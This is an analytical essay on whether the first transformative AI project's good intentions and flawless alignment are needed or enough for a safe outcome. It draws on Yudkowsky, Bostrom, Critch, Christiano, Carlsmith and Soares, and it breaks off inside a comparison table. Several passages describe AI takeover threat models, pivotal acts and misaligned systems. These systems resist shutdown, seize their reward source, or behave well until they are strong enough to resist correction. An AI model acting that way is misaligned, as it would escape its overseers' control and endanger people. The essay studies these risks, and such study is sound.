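# Conditions for a Safe Outcome from the First Transformative AI Project

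## The question and the ideas it depends on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution or more. No AI has done that yet. People who study the risks of AI disagree about how much depends on which company, government or other group first builds transformative AI, and on how well that group does its work.

The disagreement stems from a worry that an early system might give its owners enough power to shape everything that comes after it. That would be bad if the owners want to rule or do not care whom they harm. It would also be bad if they mean well but their system has a serious flaw (a fault in its goals or behaviour that could cause catastrophe once the system is powerful enough). The first project therefore seems to need both good intentions and a system free of serious flaws. This raises the questions of whether it really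 must meet both conditions, whether meeting them would be enough, and, if not, what else must go right.

"Going right" here means that humanity survives the transition, a good future remains possible, and neither an AI nor a small group of people seizes lasting control. An AI that faithfully serves a dictator fails this standard, even if its engineers did their job well.

### Needed and enough

A condition can be necessary for an outcome without being sufficient for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, which are each necessary for human life. They are not sufficient even together, since a person who has both still starves without food. The philosopher Norman Swartz covers such cases in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (1997), under a separate heading for necessary conditions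 that are not jointly sufficient. Similarly, showing that a malicious first project would bring disaster establishes that good intentions are necessary, but not whether a well-intentioned team would succeed.

A safe outcome may not even require the first project to be both good and flawless. Suppose its AI has a serious flaw, but engineers notice it while the system is still weak enough to switch off and retrain. The outcome can still be safe if they fix the flaw while they can. Similarly, a project with bad intentions may do no lasting harm if laws, rivals or its own staff hold it in check. The claim that the project must meet both conditions assumes that there are no second chances, and that assumption needs its own defence.

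Writers on AI risk call an outcome conjunctive if it needs every one of several conditions, and disjunctive if it needs only one of them. Let S stand for a benign outcome and C1, C2, ... Ck for the things it needs. "Success needs every condition" then means:

if S, then C1 and C2 and ... and Ck.

Turned round, this becomes:

if C1 fails, or C2 fails, or ... or Ck fails, then S fails.

The second line is "any one failure brings disaster", where "disaster" means anything short of a benign outcome. It sounds more alarming than the first but is logically equivalent, so nobody can consistently accept one and reject the other. On either version, success can be no more likely than the least likely condition. If that condition has a 70% chance of holding, the chance of success is at most 70%, however likely the others are. Neither version implies that the list is complete, so every condition on it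 could hold and the outcome could still be bad for a reason not on the list.

This equivalence is easily confused with a real disagreement over whether catastrophe is conjunctive or disjunctive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts two well-known treatments of AI risk that disagree in this way. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith modelled catastrophe as conjunctive, meaning that six conditions must all be true for power-seeking AI to cause it. Making any one of them false is enough to avoid that particular catastrophe. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that catastrophe is disjunctive, with many separate ways to fail, so success requires everything to go right.

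Real risks probably mix the two, a point also made in the entry, which gives an example where disaster follows if C1 and C2 are both true or if C3 is true. Applied to this subject, C1 could be "the first project's AI has a serious flaw", C2 "nobody fixes the flaw in time", and C3 "a small group uses an obedient AI to seize power". A benign outcome then requires that no such group seizes power and that the AI either has no serious flaw or is fixed in time. This sketch leaves out a great deal, but it shows that whether the AI is flawed does not by itself determine the outcome.

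### Alignment and the intelligence explosion

An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. This definition deliberately leaves open whether the developers intend anything good, so the question about the first project covers both the AI's alignment and the developers' intentions.

Misalignment can arise without anyone behaving badly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes two ways this could happen in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, an essay for the Aspen Strategy Group. First, an autonomous system is more likely to achieve almost any long-term goal if it keeps running, so it may come to resist shutdown even though nobody gave it that aim. Second, developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. A capable enough agent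 might find that it can get more reward by taking over the source of the reward than by doing the task.

The argument that all this might happen quickly goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That proviso describes the alignment problem. Good was still optimistic about the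 machine, and opened the paper with the claim that human survival depended on building one early. Good also forecast, in a passage included in organism.earth's collection of quotations, that the machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong.

Good's argument makes a feedback loop plausible without fixing its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, put the missing piece into a formula:

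rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make it smarter. While humans do the research, the effort grows slowly. Once the AI does most of it, the effort grows with the AI's own ability. In the simplest case, where effort is proportional to ability, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. If it rises in step with ability, the two cancel and progress is steady. An explosion therefore requires both machines that can design machines and research that does not get harder too fast. Good's argument does not establish the second condition, which depends on the nature of AI research.

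The number of AI systems matters as well as their ability, because developers can copy a trained system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, roughly estimates that the "population" of AI researchers could grow about 25-fold a year, because running a model of given ability was getting about ten times more efficient each year and the hardware for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

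### Takeoff, window, lead

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff that AI drives by speeding up AI research.

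The window is the time people have to find and fix problems before AI is too powerful to correct. A fast takeoff tends to mean a short window, because people do not speed up along with the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the last hundred years happen ten times as fast, so the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts only 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that deciding within twenty-four hours would have led to a quite different and riskier course.

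The lead is how many months the first project is ahead of the next. A project with a six-month lead can stop for most of that time to repair a flaw and still be first. Such a pause is a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The window is separate from the lead because it depends on the AI rather than on rivals, so a project with no competitor in sight could still run out of time. Estimates of both the lead and the window vary widely.

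The last concept, decisive strategic advantage, makes being first sound so important. Bostrom uses the term for technological and other superiority great enough for one actor to dominate the world. Whether an actor has this advantage depends on its opposition. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let one actor dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today.

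The atomic bomb is the usual test case. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter opened by the AI researcher Katja Grace (2014), one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities while it alone had the weapon. Another doubted this, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to the Germans. Grace found the scenario plausible but added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group inside the bomb project could hardly have done the same. Similarly, a company with a superior AI starts from a very different position than a government that controls such a company.

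A project's lead matters more when takeoff, the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, is short. If takeoff lasts ten years, a project three months behind is nearly as capable as the leader throughout. If it lasts three months, the same project reaches human level just as the leader reaches superintelligence.

### Three broad answers

Some people think one good actor is enough for a safe outcome. If the right people build an aligned system first, they can use it to deal with whatever comes next. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes close to this view in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, though his good actor is an alliance of democracies rather than a single laboratory. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, and writes that "every month of lead will matter for safety too".

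Others think many conditions must hold together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill co-wrote, argues against the view that everything depends on alignment. It lists further challenges, including takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence, new weapons of mass destruction, and the legal standing of digital minds. Soares's list of conditions also fits this view, and Bengio's essay mostly does. The essay argues that governments must reduce the risks of hostile states, damage to democracy, concentrated power and loss of control together, because racing to beat an adversary could make the other risks worse.

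The remaining view is that no single first project determines the outcome. In this scenario, several developers stay close in capability, none gains a decisive strategic advantage, and the outcome depends on how companies, states and institutions deal with each other over years. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, leaned toward this view in the discussion that Grace opened. He agreed that a very fast change in capability could give one project such an advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

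These answers overlap. Bengio, for one, also thinks that whoever controls the first superintelligence may gain enough power to hold back everyone else.

### Why the question is practical now

In December 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. So a small group leads, with no obvious single "first project". Its members have begun to hand their own research to AI.

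OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents already produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work. In the same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by companies and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

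Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail about three quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

Those figures come from the companies, but there is also an outside estimate for Anthropic. Staff of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their findings: Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9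 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Still, the first step of Good's loop, in which machines help to design better machines, is now ordinary practice at the leading companies.

### What could count as evidence

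Researchers have studied the question in several ways. Some use conceptual arguments to ask whether being first would confer lasting power at all. Others split the outcome into conditions and estimate the probability of each. Economists and others build mathematical models of races to see when competition leads developers to neglect safety. Forecasters extrapolate trends to estimate how long a takeoff would last, and scenario writers work through a possible future step by step. Present-day evidence comes from tests of AI systems, incidents in which those systems misbehave, and what companies and governments do when safety requires them to give something up.

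None of this tests the transition directly, because it has not happened and every system that anyone can examine today is weaker than the ones that matter most. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The low risk from those models is weak evidence about their successors, because a model can be harmless through lack of ability, and more capable models lose that protection.

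No one can repeat the transition to transformative AI. Engineers learned to build safe aircraft partly by studying crashes, but people who had permanently lost control of the world could not use what they learned in a second attempt. If a careful project came first and all went well, its success would not show whether a careless one would have ended in disaster, or whether the careful one had been lucky.

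## Conceptual arguments: does the first project decide the outcome?

In the 2008 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early and detailed argument that the first project could decide the outcome. Yudkowsky calls the goal "Friendly AI", meaning AI that acts for the benefit of humanity, which is a stronger requirement than alignment.

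### Who has to cooperate

Yudkowsky sorts strategies for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. Unanimous strategies need everyone, because they fail if even one small group defects. Majority strategies need most members of a large body, such as a country's voters or the states in the United Nations. Local strategies need only one group with enough will, talent and money to finish a particular task. Yudkowsky dismisses unanimous strategies as unworkable and thinks majority strategies sometimes work, given decades of effort. He considers local strategies usually the most practical, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing world politics.

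A strategy can be practical and still fail. Which one would work depends on how much harm a single unfriendly AI can do, and on how well Friendly AIs can protect people from it. Yudkowsky describes four cases:

| What an unfriendly AI can do | What Friendly AIs can do | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious damage, but no global catastrophe on its own | A majority of them can protect people from an unfriendly minority | Most developers |
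| Serious damage, but no global catastrophe on its own | Even one, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones | One group, with room for mistakes |
| Wipe out humanity, if it is the first past some key threshold | The first past that threshold can stop hostile AIs from arising or doing harm | One group, which must succeed on its first try and before anyone careless |
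| Wipe out humanity, even if Friendly AIs already exist | They can neither protect people nor stop researchers from building more AIs | Everyone, indefinitely |

In Yudkowsky's view, people cannot choose which row applies, because whether one defector can cause a catastrophe depends on what kinds of AI are possible. He considers the last row hopeless, because even an unlikely failure eventually happens if it has enough chances.

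The third row is what he calls a first-mover effect, which he thought the most likely. In one of his examples, two AIs are almost equally advanced. One works out how proteins fold three days before the other, invents nanotechnology (machinery built molecule by molecule) six hours before it, and uses the new machines to disable its rival. In another example, the first AI to take over the internet's computers keeps every other AI off them. In these examples, a lead of days or hours is enough, but only if some technology can turn it into lasting control, and nobody has shown that such a technology exists.

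Yudkowsky also needed a reason to expect sudden jumps in ability. His main analogy is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists stacked graphite and uranium slowly, one layer after another. With layer 57 in place, each fission could trigger at least one more on average, and the reaction could sustain itself. Suppose similarly that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to k further improvements. If k is less than 1, one initial improvement leads to a total of

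1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1 / (1 − k).

Yudkowsky compares two values of k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. If k is 0.9994, the process stops after about 1,700 improvements, but if k is 1.0006, it never stops and each round is slightly bigger than the last.

The analogy also has a gap, because passing the threshold is not enough for a fast takeoff. The speed also depends on how long each round lasts. A reactor goes critical quickly because its rounds last a fraction of a second, but a round of AI research could take much longer. At k = 1.0006, the rounds double in size about every 1,155 rounds. That takes 19 minutes if a round lasts a second, but 22 years if it lasts a week because the AI has to run experiments and train a new model.

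His other main reason comes from evolution. Natural selection acted fairly steadily on our ancestors, yet at some point their intelligence became vastly more useful, and the species went from living in caves to building skyscrapers. *Utopia in the Fog*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a takeover by one AI plausible but says there is little argument for treating it as the default. It notes that nobody has set out the evolutionary argument formally, and cites economists' findings that research generally yields less and less for the same effort.

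Yudkowsky admitted that he had no precise theory to calculate from, but he recommended preparing for a sharp jump. He compared this to designing a bridge for trucks, which will also carry cars. If progress turned out to be slow, he argued, people could switch to making most AIs Friendly and would have lost nothing. This seems right about engineering, but I doubt it applies to politics. A group that prepares to win alone may frighten the people whose cooperation it will need if no sharp jump comes.

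### Meaning well and building well

In the chapter's draft, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguishes two ways an attempt at Friendly AI can fail. Technical failure means the AI does not work the way its builders think it does. Philosophical failure means they tried to build the wrong thing, so that success would not help anyone. These correspond roughly to the two conditions on the first project, that its system have no serious flaws and that the project be well-intentioned.

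The match is only approximate, because people with excellent intentions can commit a philosophical failure. Yudkowsky's example is an AI programmed to bring about communism. The early communists were idealists who had not seen what would happen in Soviet Russia. If they could have programmed an AI, they might have given it a fixed instruction to impose their political system, although their aim was to make people happier. The AI would then have kept imposing the system even after the system had made people miserable. So besides meaning well, the builders must either choose the right goal or leave a way to discover that they chose the wrong one.

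Yudkowsky illustrates technical failure with a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then make that recognition their basic motive. He objects that a network trained to tell smiles from frowns might also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by doing what people ask, but once it is superintelligent it could get far more by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard disputed part of this critique and had by then replaced the proposal with a different one.

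Whether or not the example is a good objection to Hibbard, it shows why many writers think there may be only one chance. The flaw is there from the start, but the AI behaves well as long as it lacks the power to do anything else. By the time the flaw shows, the AI may be able to resist correction.

### Bostrom's argument, step by step

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reaches a similar conclusion through a longer, five-step argument, and each step depends on an assumption that could be false.

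1. AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence quickly. This assumes that AI research does not become much harder just as AIs take over the work.
2. The leading project gets far ahead before anyone else's takeoff begins. This assumes that its lead is long compared with the takeoff, and that nobody copies or steals its methods.
3. Being far ahead gives the project a decisive strategic advantage. This assumes that intelligence turns quickly into control over the physical world, and that everyone else's combined resources cannot make up the difference.
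4. The leader uses that advantage to form a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. This assumes that the leader is willing.
5. The singleton's choices settle the future. This assumes that it lasts and that its goals do not drift.

Bostrom bases the first step on the feedback loop in his formula, and expects AI to become easier to improve. In *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group, Katja Grace called this one of the most controversial arguments in Bostrom's book and did not think it held.

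History gives the second step some support, since leads in important technologies are often short but real. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. With either lead, a project would finish a takeoff lasting days before its rival began one. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that a leader could gain a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff.

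I think the third step is the least secure. It concerns what a superintelligence could do in the physical world while its lead lasts, which depends on technologies that do not exist yet. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI, offers one historical precedent. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom, had only modestly better ships, cannon and navigation than its rivals, yet it used them to seize key points on the sea routes of Africa and Asia and force much larger states to grant it monopolies. So a modest lead can bring great power over others. But although Portugal dominated sea lanes and coastal forts, it did not dominate the Asian empires behind them, let alone the world.

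As for the fourth step, the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to take over. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be less restrained than human leaders by things such as fear of failure and the difficulty of getting an organisation to act as one. That may be true of an AI acting on its own, but it is less clearly true of a company or government that controls one.

### The pivotal act

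Even if a well-intentioned project builds a safe and powerful AI first, another project may build a dangerous one soon afterwards. Yudkowsky's solution is a "pivotal act". According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, he coined the term for using an aligned AI to halt all competing projects that might be unsafe.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the act must be drastic, because other developers would gain the means to destroy the world between three months and two years after the first project did. He thinks any AI powerful enough to stop all of them would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. His usual example of such an act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. He would accept an AI that did this with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. So even on this view, the first system need not be flawless, as long as it can complete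 one enormous task without killing everyone.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues against the idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), mainly because of what happens before the act. A laboratory that intends to shut down everyone else by force will frighten other laboratories and give them more reason to build such an AI first. It also has to hire people who are willing to violate property rights and national borders. Its chief executive would then have to worry that one of them might steal a copy of the AI to serve their own idea of the greater good.

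Critch agrees that the world may need to change course sharply, but does not want one institution to bring about the change. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he imagines an "AI immune system" with a far more secure internet and a network of devices that physically disable any computers running rogue AI. Several states and companies would each build part of it. He argues that this attempt would be safer and more practical than one laboratory building it alone, though he does not predict that it would succeed.

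A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* replied that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they exceed those of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that nobody can judge the act separately from the years of preparation before it and the panic those years would cause. Yudkowsky criticised Critch's proposed immune system, asking who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. "I said 'burn all GPUs' to be frank about these things being scary", he wrote, adding that Critch's version sounded milder because it was vague. Another reader argued that any system complicated enough to recognise rogue AI is probably complicated enough for the AI to hack.

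I think Critch gives good reasons to expect that planning a pivotal act makes the race worse, and Yudkowsky is right that a joint version would need enormous powers of enforcement. Supporters of pivotal acts often concede that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but say that none exists and that the job falls to whoever can do it. If neither method is workable, a good first project has no reliable way to make its success last.

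### If progress is gradual

The first project matters less if no project gets far ahead. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects superintelligence to arrive through a series of gradually smarter systems. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks prominent figures' views into premises, includes his claim that developers will first build something as smart as a cat and then work up, adding guardrails as they go. That would give them many chances to find problems, but only those that show up in weak systems. The flaw in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example would not show up until the system was more powerful.

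Paul Christiano gave a more detailed argument for gradual progress in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at an important task, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one that people are already using. Each new system therefore enters a world that has partly adjusted to the previous one. Similarly, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is brilliant at it.

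Christiano also answered the argument from evolution, arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so the sudden success of humans may reflect a change in what evolution favoured. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, which should leave fewer large gains for one project to make all at once.

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates, a doubling takes over twenty years, so even a slow takeoff would bring the fastest world economic growth in history.

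Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made use of this in a 2019 reply, which argued that a slow takeoff can still produce a decisive strategic advantage. If technology advances faster, a lead of the same number of months covers more technological ground. A simple model makes the point. If capability doubles every D months, a project that is L months ahead is

2^(L/D)

times as capable as its rival. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of a year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable.

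The reply assumes that the lead, L, stays the same while the doubling time, D, shrinks. But rivals might also catch up faster, by hiring the leader's staff, copying its published ideas or using AI of their own. If L shrinks at the same rate as D, their ratio stays constant and Kokotajlo's effect disappears. Still, gradual progress does not by itself prevent one project from dominating, though some of Christiano's readers might hope it does. It does give rivals and governments time to see what is happening and react.

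### Catastrophe without a decisive winner

Kaj Sotala argued in 2018 that the usual focus on decisive strategic advantage sets too high a threshold. An AI that destroyed civilisation and was itself destroyed in the process would not have had a decisive advantage by Bostrom's definition, because it never achieved dominance. Sotala proposed a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously harm human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more.

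Many more systems could reach this lower bar, and Sotala describes several routes to it. An AI might become dangerous through skill at hacking, biology or manipulation without being superhuman at everything. It might escape its developers' control, or they might gradually hand it control because automation is profitable. Several AIs might become dangerous at about the same time. Blocking one of these routes leaves the others open, and the AI that causes the catastrophe could come from a later project as easily as from the first.

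The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further and describes existential risk without any single dangerous AI. In what she calls the accumulative type, AI systems cause many smaller harms through manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption. These harms reinforce each other and wear down a society's ability to cope, until a shock it could once have survived sets off an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the decisive type, a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, which is mostly what Yudkowsky and Bostrom have in mind.

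Critch has a similar concern. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI risks that he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, sorts most harms by what an AI's creators intended. It has a separate category for harms in which no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology. Such harms can arise even if each AI does exactly what its owner wants. As a small example, each company's pricing software may raise profits as its owner intended, while the programs together keep prices high for everyone.

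One objection to Kasirzadeh's accumulative account is that slow harms leave time for repair. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and epidemics, so the account is incomplete without a reason why they would fail this time. One possible reason is that AI damages their ability to recover, for instance by making it harder to agree on what is true or by weakening the institutions that would respond. This is plausible but hard to check in advance. If AI does have this effect, even a flawless first project would not remove the danger unless it also changed how everyone else uses AI.

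### After a careful project wins

The outcome could still go wrong even if the first project has good intentions, a large lead, and an AI with no serious flaws. In the least dramatic case, someone careless builds a powerful AI a year later.

Whether this would be fatal depends on how much easier attack is than defence. The case for a pivotal act rests on the assumption that one bad AI can do irreparable harm even in a world that already has a good one. But a good AI could help people develop vaccines quickly and secure their computers. It could also deter attackers by making retaliation certain, or help rival states reach verifiable agreements. If such measures work, the world is in one of the first two rows of Yudkowsky's table, and the careful project does not need to shut anyone down. An attacker may still have the advantage, because it needs to find only one weakness while defenders have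 to cover them all.

Theft is a more immediate danger. A trained AI is a set of files, so thieves who copy it get the product of years of work at once. They can then remove any restrictions the careful project added. Even a project with good intentions and sound engineering can lose a year's lead overnight if its security is poor.

Rivals may prefer to attack the project before it finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect others to sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, if those fail, strikes on its data centres. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly objects that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the democracies to win the race,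 seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war.

A rival's reasoning might go like this. Let p be the probability that the leader will dominate if nobody stops it, q the probability that an attack would prevent this, D the loss the rival would suffer under domination, and W the cost of attacking. Then, leaving aside everything else the rival cares about, it has reason to attack if

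p × q × D > W.

Only the rival's beliefs matter here. The leader's intentions affect D, but a rival has little reason to trust them, and a well-meaning leader can't easily prove them. W is lower for sabotage than for open war, which makes an attack more tempting. A more convincing case that the first project will decide everything also raises p, so the belief that being first is decisive can help bring about the attack that stops the leader.

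Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* calls this "first-strike instability" and concludes that people must keep a takeover by a single AI from even becoming plausible. By this reasoning, a project that could credibly share power would be safer from attack than one that only promised to use its power well.

*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* lists several problems that any careful project would face even without an outside enemy. The project would have to settle deep ethical questions for itself and would probably overlook safety problems that are hard to explain to others. A few key people would be in a position to seize enormous power, and they might persuade themselves that using it selfishly was for the common good, as *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose* warns. Most of the world might object to the risk the project was taking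 on everyone's behalf, but if the project waited for their consent, someone else would build the AI first.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom show that, under certain assumptions, the first project would settle the future. The most important assumptions concern how long the lead is compared with the takeoff, how much harm one AI can do despite others' defences, and whether rivals would let the leader finish. Someone who accepts all of them has good reason to care a great deal about who comes first. But arguments from analogy with reactors, chimpanzees and Portuguese ships cannot establish whether these assumptions are true.

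## Counting the conditions: probability breakdowns and their pitfalls

Analogies cannot show how likely the dangerous assumptions are, so some writers split the outcome into separate conditions and estimate a probability for each. This at least lets people who disagree about the total find the step they disagree about. But the total depends on how the writer divides up the question, especially on whether the writer treats survival or catastrophe as the outcome that requires many conditions.

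### What must go right

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) lists about fifteen requirements for success, in three groups. Soares expects enough of these requirements to go unmet that he puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%.

One group of conditions concerns the state of the world. There must be a way to prevent the world's destruction using an early AI that is not too capable for people to align. At least one leading organisation must know of this plan and accept it. That organisation also needs time to build the AI, align it and use it. Soares thinks this very likely means that it is several years ahead of everyone else, or that all the organisations able to build such an AI are cautious and avoid pressuring each other. Governments must also not blunder in a way that stops the plan.

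Another group of conditions concerns technical alignment. The people working on it must have a central part in how the AI is developed and used. They must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and their work must be productive. Unless many people can work on the problems in parallel, the researchers need a great deal of time. They must also do much of this work before any such AI exists to study, unless the world can hold off deploying misaligned AI until they finish.

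The caring first team appears only in the remaining group of conditions, which covers conduct inside the leading organisation and requires more than good intentions. The team must care about alignment in the right way, which for Soares rules out people who think that raising an AI with kindness is enough. Its management must be able to tell real alignment solutions from false ones under intense pressure, and present-day tests and incidents give some evidence about that ability. Staff must notice warning signs and have enough standing for others to listen. The team must not split into factions that take the technology elsewhere, or leak the technology or the insights that keep it ahead.

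A caring first project is one of about fifteen items on Soares's list. If each item were 90% likely and all were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.9^15, or about 21%. Soares does not do this multiplication, and he calls the list a toy model. He also says that some items can make up for others. A good enough technical solution might work even if the team behaves badly or countries fail to coordinate. The world might also avoid the problem, for instance by copying human brains into computers before anyone builds transformative AI, though he is pessimistic about the alternatives he knows of.

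Soares's figure leaves out deliberate misuse, because he expects the people in charge to be fairly reasonable if humanity meets all the other conditions. Someone who worries more about a small group using an obedient AI to seize power would have to add conditions to the list.

A commenter on the post, titotal, objected that it omits the important premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Soares seems to treat this as nearly certain without stating it. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence leaves much room for improvement. He pointed out that in the board game Go, a professional last beat the best AI only a year after an AI first beat a professional. That is a reason to expect AI to overtake people quickly, but a Go program can win without factories or soldiers, and its opponents cannot switch it off.

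### Catastrophe as the conjunction

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reverses the structure by listing premises that must all hold for a catastrophe to occur. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. Each percentage below is Carlsmith's probability that the premise comes true by 2070, given that all the earlier ones do.

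1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
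6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity: 95%.

Multiplying these gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. He had never put much weight on the exact number. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

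None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions the first project. Premise 4 is about "some deployed systems", whoever built them, and he expects the less responsible developers to take the risk and put pressure on the rest.

Carlsmith's last three numbers from 2021 multiply to about 0.25, so even if safe systems turn out to be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, the implied chance of catastrophe is only about one in four. He thinks people might contain a series of increasingly serious failures, each of which could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. He expects this to be harder if capabilities rise very fast, or if misaligned systems behave well until they are strong enough not to need to.

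The first two premises look much less doubtful in late 2026 than they did in 2021, because the leading companies are already competing to build agents that do research. Setting both to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged gives an overall probability of about 10%.

Other people have put very different numbers on the same premises. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed the report, arrived at 0.5%. Daniel Kokotajlo's numbers multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. An overall estimate can reasonably exceed the product because a catastrophe does not require all six premises to be true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. For this reason, Carlsmith accepts that the product is a lower bound, but he would add only a percentage point or two.

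Soares gave his own numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, using a three-premise version from the report's appendix.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
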